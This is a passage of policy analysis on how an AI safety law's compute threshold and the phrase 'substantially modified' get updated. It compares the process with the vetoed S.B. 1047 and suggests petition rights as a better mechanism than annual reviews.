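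The department can't change the definitions itself. If it recommended a new compute threshold in January 2027 and legislators passed a bill that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. A two-thirds majority could make it take effect sooner. S.B. 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027. That would have been faster but given officials more control over which companies the law covered.

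Ziosi and co-authors write that legislators who pass this kind of law early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A yearly review should help, but regular reviews have a poor record of leading to changes. In the programmes that Wagner and colleagues studied, more than 99% of revisions happened in other ways, usually because the agency noticed a problem or a company complained. Giving developers and outside researchers the right to petition for a change, with a deadline for the answer, might therefore do more than another annual report.

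The review also does not cover the phrase "substantially modified", which matters most for fixes and which large developers interpret in their own safety frameworks. A company can change its interpretation whenever it likes, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. It could accommodate a new kind of safety fix in an afternoon. If the new wording also allowed risky upgrades to be released without a report, the state would have to challenge the company in court or pass another law.
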